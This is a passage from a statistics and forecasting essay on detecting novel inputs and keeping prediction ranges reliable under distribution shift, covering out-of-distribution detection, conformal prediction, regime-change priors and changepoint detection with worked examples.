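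Detection can fail even when novel and known inputs never overlap. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider known inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1 except one, and a novel source that always produces the missing value. No finite list of known values shows which value is missing. They prove that if 10% of inputs are novel, no method can guarantee an error rate below 9% for all non-overlapping sources, compared with 10% for a detector that never flags anything.

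Stronger assumptions make detection possible, as their main results show:

| Assumption | Do enough known cases eventually suffice? | Can one say in advance how many? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and novel inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a given distance apart | Yes | If the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the probability density of one source is smooth | Yes | If the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
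| They do not overlap, and the known region is convex (has no dents or holes) | Not with two or more features | No |
| As in the previous row, and the known inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

The minimum-distance assumption is that every novel input lies more than a distance τ from anything the known source can produce. The detector can then safely accept any input within τ of a known case, and the accepted zones cover more of the known region as cases accumulate. This resembles a nearest-neighbour detector, but the guarantee requires knowing τ in advance, and τ depends on inputs nobody has seen.

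Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks often have properties that make detection easier. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is possible under certain conditions, such as when images of new objects differ clearly from the known images in style and content. They conclude that no single detector will work everywhere. A detector's success on past benchmarks is therefore good evidence only that it will detect novelty similar to the novelty in those benchmarks.

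### The convex hull and the word "interpolation"

If the known region is convex, a detector can accept every input inside the convex hull of the known cases, because no novel input can be there. But an input outside the hull is not necessarily novel. Suppose 99% of known inputs lie on the rim of a circle. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so it leaves out almost all of that 99%.

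*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is near its boundary. New cases with many features therefore tend to fall outside the convex hull of the known cases. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point has a good chance of falling inside the hull only if the sample exceeds roughly 2^(d/2) / d points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

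They found the same pattern in real images. Using a network's features for about a million ImageNet training photos, they checked how many test photos fell inside the hull. The share was 90% with 10 randomly chosen features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. The test photos came from the same collection as the training photos, so with 30 features, a detector that flagged everything outside the hull would have raised a false alarm for 99% of them.

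Balestriero and colleagues generated data from a single hidden variable that traced a winding path through many dimensions. Even with this simple cause, the sample needed for new cases to fall within the hull of the known ones grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path occupied. Two-dimensional plots can make cases outside the hull look as if they lie inside it. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, including in 8 or 12 dimensions, but when the researchers plotted such corners using eight popular methods, many appeared to lie among the others.

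*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the test is useless when there are more features than cases, because the hull is flat and a new case almost never falls inside it. Someone who compares a proposed law with 12 earlier ones on 20 features has this problem whatever the feature values are.

The term "interpolation" is therefore ambiguous. A weighted average of past outcomes counts as interpolation even when the new case is far outside the hull, so the term is no evidence that the new case resembles the old ones. Being outside the hull is also weak evidence of novelty. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the field needs better geometric definitions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited", which suggests asking how far outside the hull a case is. Distance scores roughly measure this,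 with the weaknesses already described.

### Detection in language models

The known cases for a large language model are hard to identify. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, note that companies often keep training data secret, and that even public collections are too large for computing the averages many detectors need. They replace the average of the training features with a point calculated from the model's weights, at which the model would favour no word over any other.

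They then treat each step of writing as a classification, with every possible next word or word fragment as a label. One of their scores measures how far the model's internal state would have to move before a different word became the most likely. A short average distance over the whole answer suggests that the answer is wrong. On commonsense and mathematics questions, with two small open models, this score had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The advantage can shrink when answers are only a few words long.

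Even the best of these results is modest. If the scores followed normal distributions as in the earlier example, catching 95% of wrong answers at an AUROC of 0.78 would mean flagging about 71% of the right ones. The test also concerns errors rather than novelty, and a model can get a familiar question wrong or a new one right.

A model's internal states may add little to what its output already shows. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from output information alone, then added the internal states. AUROC rose by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. Many earlier studies reported how well internal states worked alone, which does not show how much they add to output information.

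Detecting text from a different source has given mixed results. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, confidence scores also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs based on Wikipedia questions. Accepting the captions may do little harm, since the task is the same. Balachandran got better results with the Mahalanobis distance. For a model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the distance separated reviews from newsgroup posts, news articles and sentence pairs with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94.

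### Changes that leave the inputs alone

All these detectors flag unfamiliar inputs, so they cannot detect concept shift, which leaves the inputs looking the same. Garov and Chaudhuri's definition of the task makes this explicit by ignoring any label an input carries.

Suppose a state changes its eligibility rule for food stamps overnight, while the same kinds of household keep applying. Any detector score computed only from a household's recorded features and the old cases will have the same distribution before and after the change. Its AUROC for telling new applicants from old ones is therefore exactly 0.5, however many old cases there are. An ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept every household, and a model fitted to the old cases would keep predicting eligibility under the old rule.

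Adding the date as a feature does not help detect a rule change. Every new date is later than all the recorded ones, so a detector that gave the date much weight would flag every new household whether or not the rule had changed. Someone has to learn about the new rule directly or wait for decisions made under it.

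## Conformal prediction when conditions shift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns the past errors of any model into ranges with guaranteed coverage. An out-of-distribution detector can flag a case as unfamiliar but gives no range for the outcome, and a Gaussian process gives ranges with the right coverage only if its kernel and prior suit the problem. The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, so it can fail when conditions shift, but researchers have since found several ways to recover part of it.

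### Split conformal prediction with 99 cases

Suppose a forecaster has a model that predicts how many months a building project will take, and also has records of 99 finished projects that played no part in fitting the model. These 99 are the calibration cases. In the simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, a forecaster who wants 90% coverage takes four steps:

1. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the model did on it. The usual score is the size of the error in months.
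2. Rank the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest score as the threshold. Say it is 7 months.
4. For a new project, form the set of all answers whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the model predicts 30 months, the set runs from 23 to 37.

If the 100 projects, including the new one, are exchangeable, the new project's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which is why the 90th score is the threshold. With n calibration cases and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. As Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) explain in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1/(n + 1) more than that. This holds for any distribution of errors and even for a poor model,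 although a poor model leads to wide ranges.

The same steps work for labels. The score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, and the set then includes every label with a low enough score.

To give a finite range, a 90% target needs at least nine calibration cases, a 99% target needs 99, and a 99.9% target needs 999. With only five cases, like the five cities in the job-training example, a range as wide as the largest past error has a guaranteed coverage of 5/6, or 83%. A 90% set based on five cases would have to include every possible answer. The hierarchical model gave a finite range from five cities only by assuming that their rates follow a normal distribution.

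In the building example, every new project gets a range of plus or minus 7 months, however closely it resembles the other 99. Dividing each error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty lets the range vary from case to case, but the range then widens for an unusual project only if the model's uncertainty estimate is higher for that project.

### What the guarantee averages over

Programs that solve hard planning problems often find the best solution early and spend most of their time proving that nothing better exists. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, Clarke and Stellato (2026) use conformal prediction to stop these programs sooner. They trained a network to estimate how far the current solution is from the best one, and used calibration problems to set the threshold for stopping. This cut solving time by more than 60%, with a 95% guarantee that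 the solution is within 0.1% of the best. The guarantee applies to new problems from the same distribution as the calibration problems, and the 95% is an average over both the new problem and the choice of calibration problems.

A forecaster has only one calibration set, and the true coverage of the resulting ranges depends on which cases it happens to contain. With 99 cases and a 90% target, 95% of calibration sets give a true coverage between about 83% and 95%. More calibration cases would narrow this spread.

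The average over new cases matters more for novel questions. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing that applies to the rest. Prediction sets that contain the right answer for every memorised case and for none of the others meet a 90% target exactly. Someone who asked only about unfamiliar cases would get a wrong answer every time, even though the guarantee holds on average.

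Coverage of 90% for each possible input separately would be better, but Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If inputs vary continuously, any method that achieved it for every possible distribution would give ranges of infinite average length. The 90% coverage of a conformal range therefore applies to a long series of similar cases, and the probability of coverage in one particular case can be much lower.

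### Reweighting the cases when the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, the calibration cases come in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this by giving each case a weight:

w(x) = (how common inputs like x are under the new conditions) / (how common they were under the old ones)

The same formula gives the new case a weight. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases with scores at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's. If the weights are right and the relation between input and outcome has not changed, coverage is again at least 90%.

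Suppose all 99 calibration cases have a weight of 1. If the new case also has a weight of 1, the total is 100 and the threshold is the 90th smallest score, as before. If the new case has a weight of 5, the total is 104, 90% of that is 93.6, and the threshold rises to the 94th smallest score. At a weight of 11, the total is 110, 90% of that is 99, and the threshold is the largest score. Above 11, the 99 cases together make up less than 90% of the total, so no finite threshold is high enough and the set includes every possible answer.

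An unbounded set is useful because it shows that the neighbouring cases are not enough to support a 90% range. The similarity-weighted average of past outcomes does not show this.

In practice the weights differ between calibration cases. Suppose tunnels were 1% of past projects and will be 20% of new ones. A tunnel then has a weight of 20, and any other project has a weight of 0.80/0.99 = 0.81. If one of the 99 calibration cases is a tunnel, that single case holds about a fifth of their weight. A new tunnel gets an unbounded set, because the calibration cases hold only 83% of the total. Other new projects get a finite range, but it has to be at least as wide as the model's error on the one past tunnel. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

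(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which in this example gives 21 instead of 99.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They fitted a simple model to a quarter of the data, calibrated it on another quarter, and drew a shifted test set in which some kinds of measurement were much more common than in the original data. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal ranges covered 90.2% of the unshifted test cases but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%. With weighting, coverage also varied more from one random split to the next, as expected with a smaller effective sample.

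In that test the researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift. When the weights are unknown, a forecaster can train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This worked well in the same experiment, with coverage of 91.0%, but the classifier had only five features to handle and hundreds of new inputs to learn from.

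The weight estimates are least reliable for inputs that were rare under the old conditions, because these inputs have large weights and few old cases are available for estimating them. For about 2% of cases in the wing experiment, one type of classifier gave a probability of 1 that the input came from the new conditions, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probability at 0.99, so the cap rather than the data determined the largest weights. If an input could never have occurred under the old conditions, no finite weight is correct and the guarantee does not apply. Under hard shift in the engineering benchmark, the weighted method usually gave no finite range.

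Even a small region with a large weight can weaken the guarantees that hold for a particular calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else, so the region's share of cases rises from about 0.05% to 1%. Bounds that depend on the largest weight reduce the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of about 21. The rule of thumb above would reduce it by only about 17%, so the two approaches can give very different estimates of how much evidence a forecaster has.

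A more basic problem with a question that comes up only once is that the weight compares two distributions of inputs, and a single new case doesn't show what the new distribution is. A forecaster would have to imagine a population of similar questions and guess how common each kind is, which brings back the reference class problem.

### A bound for any kind of shift

Reweighting by input does nothing about concept shift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derive a guarantee that holds whatever has changed. The forecaster gives each past case a weight between 0 and 1, chosen in advance without looking at the data, and the new case has a weight of 1. The threshold comes from the weighted scores as before. With a 90% target,

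coverage ≥ 90% − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data set would change if past case i and the new case traded places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the two cases' distributions.

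Suppose that 50 of the 99 calibration cases are recent, with a d of 0.02, and 49 are old, with a d of 0.4. With equal weights, the possible loss of coverage is (50 × 0.02 + 49 × 0.4) / 100, or about 21 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage is 69%. Giving the old cases a weight of 0.1 raises it to 85%, and ignoring them raises it to 88%. But ignoring the old cases leaves fewer to calibrate on, which usually makes the ranges wider or less stable. If every past case has a weight of 0, coverage is certain because the range contains every possible answer.

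Barber and colleagues show that fixed weights do not reduce coverage if the cases turn out to be exchangeable. The weights based on inputs do not have this guarantee. They also prove a tighter version of the bound, in which dᵢ compares only the model's errors, so a change in features that the model ignores does not affect it. In data on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal ranges fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while ranges that gave more weight to recent cases stayed close to it.

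To use the bound as a guarantee, a forecaster needs to know the distances. These depend on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes under the new conditions, and a novel case has no outcomes from those conditions yet. Barber and colleagues say that a qualitative idea of the likely change is usually enough for choosing weights. If conditions drift gradually, for example, weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past should work well. Relying on a qualitative idea is reasonable for electricity demand, which changes in familiar ways, but for a question without precedent that idea is a guess about whether the old pattern still holds.

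At worst, the new case comes from a distribution that doesn't overlap with the old one, so every dᵢ is 1. For a 90% set to be finite, the past cases must hold at least 90% of the total weight, so the possible loss of coverage is at least 90 percentage points and the guaranteed coverage is zero. The forecaster could still get a narrow range from the formula, with no sign of the problem in the calculation.

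The bound also doesn't give the direction of the error. The ranges will be too narrow if outcomes have become more variable since the calibration cases, and too wide if they have become less variable. Barber and colleagues note that nobody can tell which to expect without further assumptions.

### Adjusting the range after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid having to know the shift by learning from mistakes. Their method suits a series of forecasts in which each outcome arrives before the next forecast. It keeps a working error level, αₜ, and updates it after every outcome:

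αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last range missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it. A miss lowers the working level, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it slightly.

With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take it from 0.1 to 0.055, then to 0.01, and then to −0.035. The first two misses only widen the range, but the third makes it unbounded because the working level is now below zero. The range stays unbounded for seven forecasts, all of which count as hits, until the working level is back at zero.

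The long-run coverage is right because one miss moves the working level as far as nine hits move it the other way. The level can't rise or fall forever, so about one forecast in ten has to miss. With these settings, the number of misses in the first T forecasts is never more than 0.1T + 2.9, however the data change, so at most 12 of the first 100 forecasts can miss. But the first three can all miss, so the bound doesn't guarantee coverage for any single forecast.

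This makes the method suitable for an electricity company that forecasts demand every hour and can tolerate three bad hours while it learns that conditions have changed. The method doesn't help with a single irreversible decision, such as where to bury nuclear waste, because the first range is just the ordinary conformal range from the old cases, and the correction comes only after the outcome that range was supposed to cover. Even in a long series, the misses tend to cluster just after a change, when a good range would be most useful. Average coverage of 90% can also include many unbounded ranges, which are uninformative because they contain every possible outcome.

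The step size matters too. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the ranges adapt slowly when the step is small. A large step makes them jump after every miss. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), explains that the step should be proportional to how much the ideal working level varies over time. Nobody knows that variation in advance, so Gibbs, Candès and others have developed versions that tune the step as outcomes arrive. These versions still need a series of outcomes, as do the change-point models that try to date a break in the record.

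### Measured coverage when outcomes from the new conditions are available

In 2026, several groups measured how well conformal sets perform with different amounts of information about the new conditions. Zhou and colleagues studied the easiest situation, in which a forecaster has an old model and a small sample of new cases with known outcomes. Calibrating on the new sample restores average coverage whatever the shift, but the old model may be much worse on some new cases than on others.

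One solution is to train a second model, called an audit model, on half of the new sample. It predicts whether the old model's answer is right, which is often easier than learning the right answers from scratch. The other half is for calibration. The resulting prediction sets can be large where the audit model predicts that the old model will be wrong, and small elsewhere.

In the paper's main simulation, cases have one of five labels, and after the shift the labels become random for a minority of cases. The paper gives this minority as 10%, but the reported averages imply about 18%. With 2,000 new cases and a 90% target, ordinary conformal sets covered exactly 90% of cases overall, but over 99% of the easy cases and only 46% of the hard ones. Increasing the sample to 5,000 made no difference, because the method was already meeting its overall target.

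Three versions of the audited method covered 87% to 93% of the hard cases. Their sets for those cases contained four or five of the five labels on average, which is appropriate when the label is random. Retraining the whole model on the new sample covered only 70% of the hard cases and gave larger sets overall. With 200 new cases, the audited versions covered 56% to 74% of the hard ones, because the audit model had too little data to learn from. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in tumour images, where 10% of the new cases came from a hospital that the old model had never seen.

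### Measured coverage without new outcomes

A forecaster who has new inputs but no outcomes can use pseudo-calibration, which treats the model's own answers to those inputs as correct. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) explains why the simple version gives too little coverage. The score is lowest for whichever label the model prefers, so assuming this label is always right makes the model's errors look smaller than they are. With the paper's score, the prediction sets contain at most one label, and coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy.

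Siahkali and colleagues improve on this by keeping the model's answer where it is confident and substituting a random label where it is unsure. They choose the cutoff for "unsure" using old cases with known labels. The random labels raise the scores and therefore the threshold. The table shows coverage against a target of 80%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. CIFAR-10 contains small photos of ten kinds of object, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The shift consists of visual noise and a change in appearance.

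| Test | Calibrated on old cases | Model's own answers | Random labels where unsure | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mild shift | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, medium shift | 52% (0.9) | 49% (0.8) | 91% (3.8) | 80% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-10, strong shift | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| MNIST, strong shift | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |

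Calibration on old cases failed badly, and the size of the prediction sets did not reveal the failure. On CIFAR-10, the sets stayed about the same size as coverage fell from 76% to 30%. Using random labels helped a great deal on CIFAR-10, but it made the sets larger than necessary under the mild and medium shifts. On the digits, the same method reached only 53% coverage under the strongest shift. Without true labels, a forecaster could not have known which of the two results to expect.

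Siahkali and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the coverage of pseudo-calibrated sets. The bound is the target coverage minus the sum of the classifier's average loss on old data and a term that grows with the size of the shift. The proof assumes that the mix of labels hasn't changed and that the size of the shift is limited. They argue that such a limit is natural where physics constrains the disturbance, as with a camera in poor light. Changes in laws or human behaviour have no comparable limit.

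In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested how conformal thresholds perform on new questions without any correction. C-GRPO is a method for training language models to reason, in which the model writes several answers to each question and the thresholds determine when it has written enough. They trained and calibrated a small open model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%. They then applied the same thresholds to three other sets of questions.

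| Test questions | Estimated distance from GSM8K | Calculated minimum coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 (mixed, harder mathematics) | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

The share of misses rose from 12% to 30% as the questions moved further from the calibration set. Each test used 200 to 400 questions, so the random error is about two or three percentage points, much less than that rise. Fayyazi and colleagues calculate the minimum coverage by starting with the target coverage, then subtracting the distance from the calibration set and a small allowance for that set's size. Measured coverage stayed above this minimum in every test, and it fell short of the target by 60% to 75% of the distance.

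The calculated minimum is weaker than a guarantee because the theorem requires the true distance between the sources, and Fayyazi and colleagues estimated it. They used three features: how often the model solves the questions, how much its answers vary in length, and how many words the questions share with the calibration set. Two sources can be alike on these features but differ in other ways, which would make the estimate too low. Measuring how often the model solves the new questions also requires their correct answers, and anyone who has those could recalibrate on them directly. Without them, no one would have had a measured basis for expecting 70% coverage on the science questions instead of 88%.

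## Allowing for a change of regime

A forecaster with no outcomes from the new situation can still assign some probability to the old cases no longer applying, and separately estimate what would happen in that case.

### When neighbouring cases understate the risk

Interpolation can err in either direction, but several conditions tend to make it underestimate the risk. One is that a variable that drives the outcome has moved outside its past range. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecaster could have noted that US inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the previous 30, which gives a base rate of 0% to 20%. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* explains that this base rate was a poor guide because hardly any of those years included a shock like a global pandemic. Beck, a professional forecaster, stayed too close to the base rate and did not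 foresee the surge in prices.

Neighbouring cases may also depend on a single cause that could fail. Suppose 200 chemical plants have excellent safety records, and the same national inspectorate checks them all. Their records show what happens while the inspectorate does its job, but not what would happen if a government closed it. Adding another 200 plants under the same inspectorate would not help.

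Records often leave out failures. Suppose 4 of the 80 firms on a trade register made heavy losses last year, a rate of 5%. If another 20 firms went bankrupt and dropped off the register, the true rate is 24 out of 100, or 24%. Picking the most similar firms from the register would not correct the error.

Most of the expected harm can also come from outcomes that nobody has seen. Suppose accidents in an industry kill ten people a year on average, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill a million. The disaster accounts for 99% of expected deaths, but a 50-year record has a 95% chance of not containing one. A similarity-weighted average of a record without one would give the disaster a probability of zero. A forecaster who relied on that record would be right about a typical year but would underestimate expected deaths by a factor of about 100.

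### A two-part estimate

Sometimes a forecaster can repair the record, for instance by tracing the bankrupt firms. Otherwise, the simplest correction is to split the estimate in two. Let p be the interpolated probability, r the chance that a new regime applies, and q the probability of the outcome under that regime. Then

probability = (1 − r) × p + r × q

If p is 0.1%, r is 5% and q is 20%, the first part is 0.095% and the second is 1%, for a total of about 1.1%. The total is about eleven times the interpolated figure, and the second part accounts for more than 90% of it. Halving p would lower the total only to about 1.05%, while halving r would lower it to about 0.6%. Further study of the neighbouring cases is therefore of little use here unless it improves the estimate of r or q.

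The correction matters much less when p is larger. With the same r and q, an interpolated 10% becomes 10.5%, and an interpolated 50% falls to 48.5% because the new regime is then the safer one.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to the chance that a scientific argument is wrong. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

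Retraction rates give a rough value for the chance of a flaw. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can, in general, lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when p is one in a billion, almost any value of q is higher. They also point out that a second, independent argument for the low figure reduces the chance that both are flawed. Neighbouring cases rarely offer such independence, since a single change can make all of them irrelevant.

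The value of q is usually the hardest to estimate because, by assumption, the old cases are of little use for it. A forecaster might look at what happened soon after earlier regime changes, such as how banks fared after past deregulations. If the evidence supports only a range for q, the answer should be a range too. In the first example, values of q from 5% to 50% give totals from 0.3% to 2.6%.

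### How often trends break

Counting how often comparable trends broke gives a starting value for r. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in technology, including the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the energy of explosives per unit of weight. It classed a jump as large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and as robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years by this measure. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump.

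These data support very different values of r for different questions. Such jumps occurred about 0.001 times per trend per year on average, which makes r about 1% for a question ten years ahead. It would be 1.4% for a question about the next data point in a trend, and 32% for a question about whether a trend breaks at any time in a long history. If p is 0.1% and q is 20%, the total is 0.3% when r is 1% and 6.5% when r is 32%.

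AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower figure of 8%. It reports a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies and assumes that a third of these, or 4, would pass the test for large, robust jumps.

Whether something counts as a break also depends on what curve people expected. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876, but it never jumped that far ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

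Whether a forecaster records a change of regime also depends on the threshold they set. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many AI tests on a common scale, found a lasting increase in the pace of progress in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling that the paper had set as its threshold for an acceleration. A forecaster who counted any increase of 50% or more would record a break.

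Even a reliable r for a group does not show which member will change. Economies are an example with many cases. In any given decade, a country has about a 25% chance of starting a period of faster growth that lasts at least eight years. But Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, found that the vast majority of these episodes were unrelated to the standard explanations, and that most economic reforms did not lead to one. A forecaster can therefore justify only a modest move from 25% for a particular country.

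### Mixture priors in clinical trials

Once outcomes from the new situation start to arrive, they can change r as well as the estimate. Medical statisticians have a method for this because they often reuse results from earlier trials so that a new trial can recruit fewer patients. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, combine a prior from a hierarchical model of the earlier trials with a vague prior, in case the new patients differ. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets these as two competing models, one that borrows from the old data and one that ignores them. The weight on the vague prior measures how sceptical the statistician is about the old data.

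Suppose earlier trials suggest that about 1% of patients have a certain side effect. A forecaster can represent this belief with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). Each new patient adds 1 to a if the side effect occurs and 1 to b if it does not. Beta(2, 198) therefore has a mean of 1% and counts for about as much as data from 200 patients. The vague prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The forecaster gives the first prior a weight of 90% and the vague prior a weight of 10%.

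Two of the first ten patients then have the side effect. Under Beta(2, 198), the chance of exactly two cases in ten was 0.57%. Under the uniform prior it was 9.1%, since all 11 possible counts were equally likely. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 0.52% and 0.91%, so the weight on the earlier trials falls to 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.91), or about 36%. After updating on the ten patients, the prior from the earlier trials gives a rate of 1.9% and the uniform prior gives 25%. The weighted average is about 17%.

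The table shows how the estimate would respond to other results.

| Side effects in ten patients | Weight on earlier trials | Estimate with the mixture | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet tested | 90% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 99% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 3% | 32% | 2.4% |

In the first row, before any patient has taken part, the mixture gives 5.9% instead of 1%, because the vague prior has a mean of 50%. Ten patients without the side effect remove nearly all of this excess. But someone who has to decide before seeing any outcomes has only the higher estimate, and may reject a safe treatment because of it.

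Using a less extreme vague prior, Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, lowers the starting estimate to 1.9%. After two side effects in ten patients, the estimate still rises to 11%.

Making the vague prior too wide can leave most of the weight on the old data even when a new result contradicts them. Suppose the old data predict a measurement of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the new result is 4. If a vague prediction with a standard deviation of 10 starts with 10% of the weight, the weight on the old data falls from 90% to 3%. If the vague prediction has a standard deviation of 1,000, the weight on the old data falls only to 75%, because the wider prediction spreads its probability so thinly that a result near 4 is very unlikely under it too. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox.

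Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, found that the weight, centre, width and shape of the vague prior all strongly affect a trial's error rates. They report no consensus on how to choose among such methods or their settings. No choice can improve results both when the old data agree with the new and when they conflict. Weru and colleagues also warn that the updated distribution can have two separate peaks, a sign that the conflict remains unresolved. In the example with two side effects, reporting that the rate is probably either about 2% or about 25% is more informative than reporting only the average of 17%.

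*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) includes a method that uses the new data to set the vague prior's weight. It chooses the smallest weight at which the results no longer conflict with the mixture at the usual 5% significance threshold. In the example, that weight would be about 5%. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but only after outcomes exist. Before then, the method gives no reason to doubt the old data.

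### Finding a change as outcomes arrive

A mixture prior suits a single break between the old cases and the new ones, but in a continuing series a break could come at any time. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the "run length", the time since the last change. Their method assigns a probability to every possible run length and makes a prediction for each from only the outcomes in that run. The forecast is the average of these predictions, weighted by their probabilities. After each outcome, run lengths whose predictions fit it well gain probability.

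The method also needs a hazard rate, which is the chance that the current run ends at the next step. If changes come every λ steps on average and are equally likely at every step, the hazard rate is 1/λ.

Suppose a factory has gone 50 months without an accident, and a forecaster is sure that all 50 belong to the same regime. The chance of a regime change next month (the hazard rate) is 1 in 100, and after a change every accident rate is equally likely. Laplace's rule gives a 1/52 (1.9%) chance of an accident next month if the regime hasn't changed, and 1/2 if it has. The forecast is 0.99 × 1.9% + 0.01 × 50%, or 2.4%.

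An accident next month raises the probability that a change has occurred from 1% to 21%. A second accident the month after raises it to 83%, and the probability of an accident in the following month is then 63%. Laplace's rule with no allowance for change would give 3/54, or 5.6%. With a lower hazard rate, the forecaster reacts more slowly. At 1 in 1,000, the probability of a change after the two accidents would be only 32%.

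Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements of rock taken while drilling a well, on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and on British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In the drilling data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the average reading changed abruptly, and the forecasts became less certain just afterwards. Adams and MacKay set the average time between changes themselves, at 250 measurements for the well, 250 trading days for the share index and 1,000 weeks for the mines.

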